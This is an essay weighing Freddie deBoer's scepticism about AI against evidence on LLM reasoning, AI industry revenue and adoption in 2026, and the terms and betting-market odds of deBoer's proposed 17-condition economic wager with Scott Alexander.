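Near the end of that careful article, Alexander wondered whether people would still be growing old and taking insulin in 2070, and added: "If not, what are we even doing here?" DeBoer was struck by the drop in rigour. He thinks such hopes arise partly because people are dissatisfied with modern life and no longer believe in gradual improvement, and partly because we each experience the world from the inside and so tend to feel that our own time is special. He places AI belief in a long line of end-times faiths, including that of the Xhosa who starved after slaughtering their cattle because a girl had prophesied rebirth and the departure of the British. He says believers really want release from commuting, student loans and death.

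DeBoer is right that some AI maximalists want deliverance. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviews a book by Adam Becker that opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity, which include perfect health and immortality. But many AI maximalists expect AI to kill them, and a wish for deliverance explains this less easily. DeBoer would probably reply with what he says about the fear of terrorism after the September 11 attacks, that "there was such yearning in that fear". If fear is a form of yearning, however, it is hard to think of a belief about AI that would be evidence against his theory.

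DeBoer's other main example is the political scientist Yascha Mounk, whose *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* compares sceptics to observers in early 19th-century Manchester who failed to see that the first factories mattered. Mounk describes three kinds of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it merely matches patterns, and that it will have little economic effect. He replies that chatbots already rival all but the most gifted humans in most fields, and that if they do weeks of skilled work in moments, the world will change regardless of how they do it. He is also unpersuaded by slow adoption. He says AI matches the best doctors at many diagnostic tasks, but that regulation and the medical profession's interests have kept practice much the same.

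DeBoer accuses Mounk of arguing by assertion, and the accusation has some merit. Mounk says little to support his claim that machines combining intellectual and physical skill will arrive in the relatively near future. His comparison with Manchester also relies on hindsight, since he chose a revolution that happened, while deBoer chooses prophecies that failed. It would help to know how often well-informed people have been right when they predicted a technological revolution, but neither writer counts this.

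Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. The Wright brothers may have longed to escape the ground, but their plane still flew. DeBoer is right, though, that motives matter when the only evidence is someone's word. When the journalist Kevin Roose defends AI executives' claims on the grounds that the executives are sincere, deBoer replies that their wealth depends on people believing them. Their confidence should therefore count for little. The same caution applies to sceptics, some of whom write for a living and have reasons to hope that machines will never write well. Whatever each side's motives, we still have to look at what the systems do.

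### Do language models reason?

DeBoer argues that "LLMs don't reason." He defends the description of LLMs as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper for systems that recombine patterns in text without understanding it. He also invokes the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

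The first of deBoer's three pieces of evidence is that ChatGPT lost badly at chess to a 1970s video game console. This counts against Mounk's claim that chess is among the things chatbots do astonishingly well. But deBoer presumably doesn't think the console reasons either, so the game is a poor test of reasoning.

DeBoer also points to hallucinations, the industry's term for confident inventions. Within ten minutes of trying, he got ChatGPT to confirm his false memory of the contestants on an old television show. He says it matters that this happens at all, because nobody can let such a system make urgent medical decisions unsupervised. He adds that hallucinations are getting worse as models become more powerful, but gives no figures. Hallucinations are a reason to check what a model produces, but they don't show that it can't reason, since people also misremember things with total confidence.

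Finally, deBoer says that LLMs usually deny that they can reason, and asks why they would lie. But if he is right about how LLMs work, their denials are only plausible strings of text and are no evidence of what happens inside them.

DeBoer argues against Mounk that "it doesn't matter what LLMs can do", because his claim is about how they work. Yet he cites the chess defeat as evidence for that claim. If failures are evidence of how LLMs work, so are their successes, which included some remarkable ones by the end of 2026.

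DeBoer had written in The Free Press that LLMs could synthesize information, but not better than an educated adult. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) lists this with two cryptanalysis results from July and ten new mathematical results that OpenAI published in August. Schneier, writing in August, still judged AI models to be nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians.

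These results refute the claim that LLMs can only do tricks, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models merely repeat what people have written. They also largely answer his question about what AI can do that people couldn't do by other means, since mathematicians had failed to settle the unit distance conjecture for 80 years. They don't resolve his worry about reliability, because mathematicians can check proofs and discard the bad ones, while a doctor in an emergency may have no time to check. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said that summer that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

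The claim about mechanism is harder to test, but deBoer made part of it testable in early 2026. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, he contrasts human thought with a system that produces one token, or fragment of text, at a time. He suggests that such a system starts a sentence without knowing how it will end.

Researchers at Anthropic had already found a counterexample. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal features for "rabbit" were active, and it ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model still produced one token at a time, but it had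 chosen a rhyme in advance and wrote the line to reach it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to reasoning in the ordinary sense. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento, so it had evidently combined two facts through an intermediate step. The study also gives a reason to distrust what models report about themselves. Claude added two numbers by running an approximate calculation alongside an exact one for the last digit, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

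Anthropic sells these models, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, a few clear cases are enough to refute a claim that something never happens. DeBoer could reply, like Searle, that no computation of this kind amounts to thinking. But that is no reason to expect little from AI, because a machine that understands nothing could still prove theorems and do people's jobs.

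## 2026: the wager that the US economy will stay normal

In a long footnote to *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer sketched a near future in which AI disappoints. Revenue keeps lagging behind investment, and cheap open models undercut expensive ones. Companies find LLMs too unreliable for law, finance and other work where mistakes have serious consequences. Gains from extra computing power level off, several LLM companies do badly on the stock market, and the public turns against the technology. LLMs survive as better autocomplete, search and coding help. He called this scenario uncertain but "perfectly plausible", and couldn't see why it should offend anyone.

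He gave no dates for it, so any part could still come true, but by December 2026 some parts were much closer to coming true than others.

### Revenue, adoption and the backlash

The financial forecasts have done worst. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). On November 19 it sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, and they closed their first day up 17% (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The price fell below the offer price within a week (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune), but by December 4 it was about 45% above it (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). Anthropic may not be typical of the industry, since OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly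 stagnating.

Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue may grow fast enough to cover them, but deBoer's doubt that the investment will pay off is still reasonable.

He was more nearly right about adoption. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 16% of US employees use AI at work every day. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August), McKinsey reported that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, a share that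 had stopped growing. Use at work is still rising gradually, but four years after ChatGPT came out, most American businesses don't use AI, and a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the industry's revenue.

Computing power has not reached a plateau, though its growth has slowed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. DeBoer's forecast was mainly about what AI can do with that power, and the mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a plateau in AI's abilities. People have also announced plateaus too early before. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, recalls that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus declared that deep learning was hitting a wall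 in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and that similar reports appeared in late 2024.

The backlash has partly arrived. Voters in the November 2026 elections widely rejected AI boosters and new data centres, according to the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by critics of AI who welcomed the result. *What I learned arguing about AI on Bluesky* (Bartanen, 2026) describes an education professor's first impression of the social network, where the usual view seemed to be that AI was another fad that billionaires had forced on everyone. DeBoer expected hostility to come with a bust, as people tired of a product that had let them down. It came during a boom instead, and Bartanen thinks people are talking about AI more because progress has sped up.

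### The 17 conditions

By early 2026 deBoer was tired of other people's forecasts. The columnist Ross Douthat had urged readers to pay more attention to AI, citing Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to one another. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, deBoer called Moltbook a parlour trick and said that in 2026 he wanted only "proof of what AI is actually, genuinely doing, now, today".

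Soon afterwards, deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would remain "normal" through February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the terms, under which deBoer wins only if all 17 conditions hold on February 14, 2029.

| Area | What must be true for deBoer to win |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force; no occupational category has lost half its jobs |
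| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; inflation has averaged between -2% and 18% a year |
| Large companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
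| White-collar work | Employment is down by at most 35% in professional and business services, and by at most 45% among software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined; real median pay in computing and mathematics is down by at most 60%; graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean |

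In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's reasons for choosing these measures. In deBoer's view, nobody has defined AGI or the singularity scientifically, so believers can keep changing the criteria, whereas economic statistics are "more-or-less objective and measurable". If AI is about to revolutionize everything, he argued, it should cause mass job losses, a productivity explosion or some other large change in the data.

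Many people objected that the limits were so wide that deBoer could hardly lose. He evidently replied in a comment under Kling's post, since the comment defends "my 18% unemployment figure". He wrote that he thought the whole point was that AI would soon put a large number of people out of work. He added that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier, during the pandemic, so a much lower limit could have lost him the bet for reasons unrelated to AI.

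The limits are also stricter together than they look individually. Suppose AI pushed unemployment from 4% to 18% over three years while output kept growing by 2% a year. Output per worker would rise by about 24%, so deBoer would lose on productivity before he lost on unemployment. The upper limit on GDP adds very little, because output could rise by 35% while productivity rose by less than 20% only if Americans worked at least 12% more hours.

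Growth was well within the wager's limits by late 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter. Three years at that pace would add about 13%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before. It would have to grow almost four times as fast to reach the 8% limit.

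DeBoer's own reasoning implies that winning the bet would not show AI to be unimportant. In TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview from that February, he says the internet and the smartphone reshaped society profoundly, yet productivity and GDP grow at nearly the same rates as in the mid-1990s. A technology as important as the internet could therefore leave all 17 conditions intact. He accepts that AI will be meaningful and will eliminate some jobs. The bet tests only whether it will do something far bigger by 2029.

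### Alexander's offer of a longer bet

Alexander declined the three-year bet. According to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this profound might take a few more years. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." The two had not agreed on terms when deBoer gave his interview on February 18.

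DeBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and then retreats to a modest one when challenged. He had made the same complaint in his essay on the machine god, saying that believers use the most extravagant language they can find and then ask critics to be realistic. According to TBPN Digest's account of the interview, he cited Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. He said anyone who believed that should not find 18% unemployment extravagant.

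Amodei's best-known forecast is narrower. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Most of that range is below deBoer's limit. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, would have been a better target. Precariat Musings quotes him as saying in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. That deadline passes in August 2027, well before the wager ends.

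Whether Alexander has retreated depends on what he claimed. His boldest claim is *AI 2027*, which he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as "our scenario trying to forecast the next few years of AI progress". Having a year in the title encouraged people to read it as the date of the revolution, and deBoer had some excuse for doing so.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He published these figures in June, four months after the exchange, so they can't prove what he thought in February, but they fit the early-2030s median he gave then fairly well. A straight line between the first two figures puts the chance of AGI by February 2029 at just under 30%, and the economic effects would come later still. Someone with those beliefs should therefore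 turn down an even-money bet against the economy staying normal until then.

By the same numbers, a bet on 2036 has close to even odds. If AGI needed two or three years to disrupt the economy, it would have to arrive by about 2033, which Alexander thinks slightly less likely than not. He offered to bet money on a date at which he could easily lose, so the charge that he was retreating to safety doesn't hold up. The longer bet would also test deBoer's own prediction, made in January 2025, that life in ten years would be more or less the same.

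Kling also makes the case for a longer period. Leaving aside the condition about occupations, he gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but he expects many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six or eight years. If so, deBoer could win the bet in 2029 and still turn out to be wrong about AI.

DeBoer and Alexander could also have reached a deal by changing the odds. If deBoer had staked $5,000 against Alexander's $1,000, Alexander would have needed only a one-in-six chance of disruption by 2029 to break even. Those odds should have suited deBoer too, if he thinks talk of an imminent revolution is as baseless as he says.

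### What the betting markets implied

In late February 2026, traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all 17 conditions. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all 17 holding would be about 17% (0.9^17).

A companion market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, gave each condition its own probability. In April these ranged from 92% for the Gini coefficient condition to 71% for the condition that no occupational category would lose half its jobs. Multiplying all 17 probabilities, as if the conditions were independent, gives about an 8% chance that all of them hold. Traders evidently expected the conditions to be correlated, reasonably, since a depression or an AI revolution would cause several to fail at once.

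The chance that all 17 conditions hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it is at most 71%. Dividing 61% by 71% gives 86%, roughly the chance traders gave the other 16 conditions if no category lost half its jobs. The two prices come from different months, but the result suggests that the occupations condition accounted for most of the traders' doubt. One commenter put the chance of breaking any of the others at no more than 1 in 1,000. A bot running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 85% to 90% as a fairer price for the whole bet, and another user remarked that AI models seem to expect little from AI.

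One condition of deBoer's wager was probably riskier than he intended. He wrote that no single BLS "occupational category" would lose half its jobs, without saying how broad a category he meant. The official classification has 23 major groups, such as healthcare support, and 867 detailed occupations. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 2% for the major groups and 58% for the detailed occupations. Traders disagreed about which he meant, and one said interpreters and translators were already very vulnerable to AI.

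This flaw bothered people who otherwise agreed with him. In *zeshen's shortform* on LessWrong, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one, while expecting AI models to beat benchmarks faster than even optimists predict. Kling thought it rash to risk losing the bet because one tiny job category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Counting only occupations with at least, say, a million workers would have fixed the problem.

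Another commenter on Manifold refused to bet because the terms could reward the wrong person. GDP growth of 30% in three years would be extraordinary for a rich country and would support Alexander's view of AI, but deBoer's limit allows it. And Alexander could win because one small occupation collapsed in an otherwise ordinary economy. The productivity condition would probably make Alexander the winner in the first case, but nothing in the terms addresses the second. DeBoer could also lose because of a war or another pandemic, since the terms apply whatever the cause.

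### A bet on growth alone

In August 2026 MacAskill made a simpler bet with the economist Benjamin Moll. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. He staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, so he breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Three other people joined on the same terms, bringing the total stakes to $60,000 against $240,000.

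These terms avoid several of the problems with deBoer's. They use a single official statistic, so no small occupation can decide the result. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and a war or pandemic that shrank the economy would not win the bet for MacAskill. The 4:1 odds also let someone bet on a revolution they think is unlikely, which Alexander could not do at even odds.

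But Moll's bet covers only explosive growth, while deBoer's also covers jobs, pay and inequality. If AI put a fifth of American workers out of a job by 2029 while GDP grew at its usual pace, deBoer would lose his bet and Moll could still win his.
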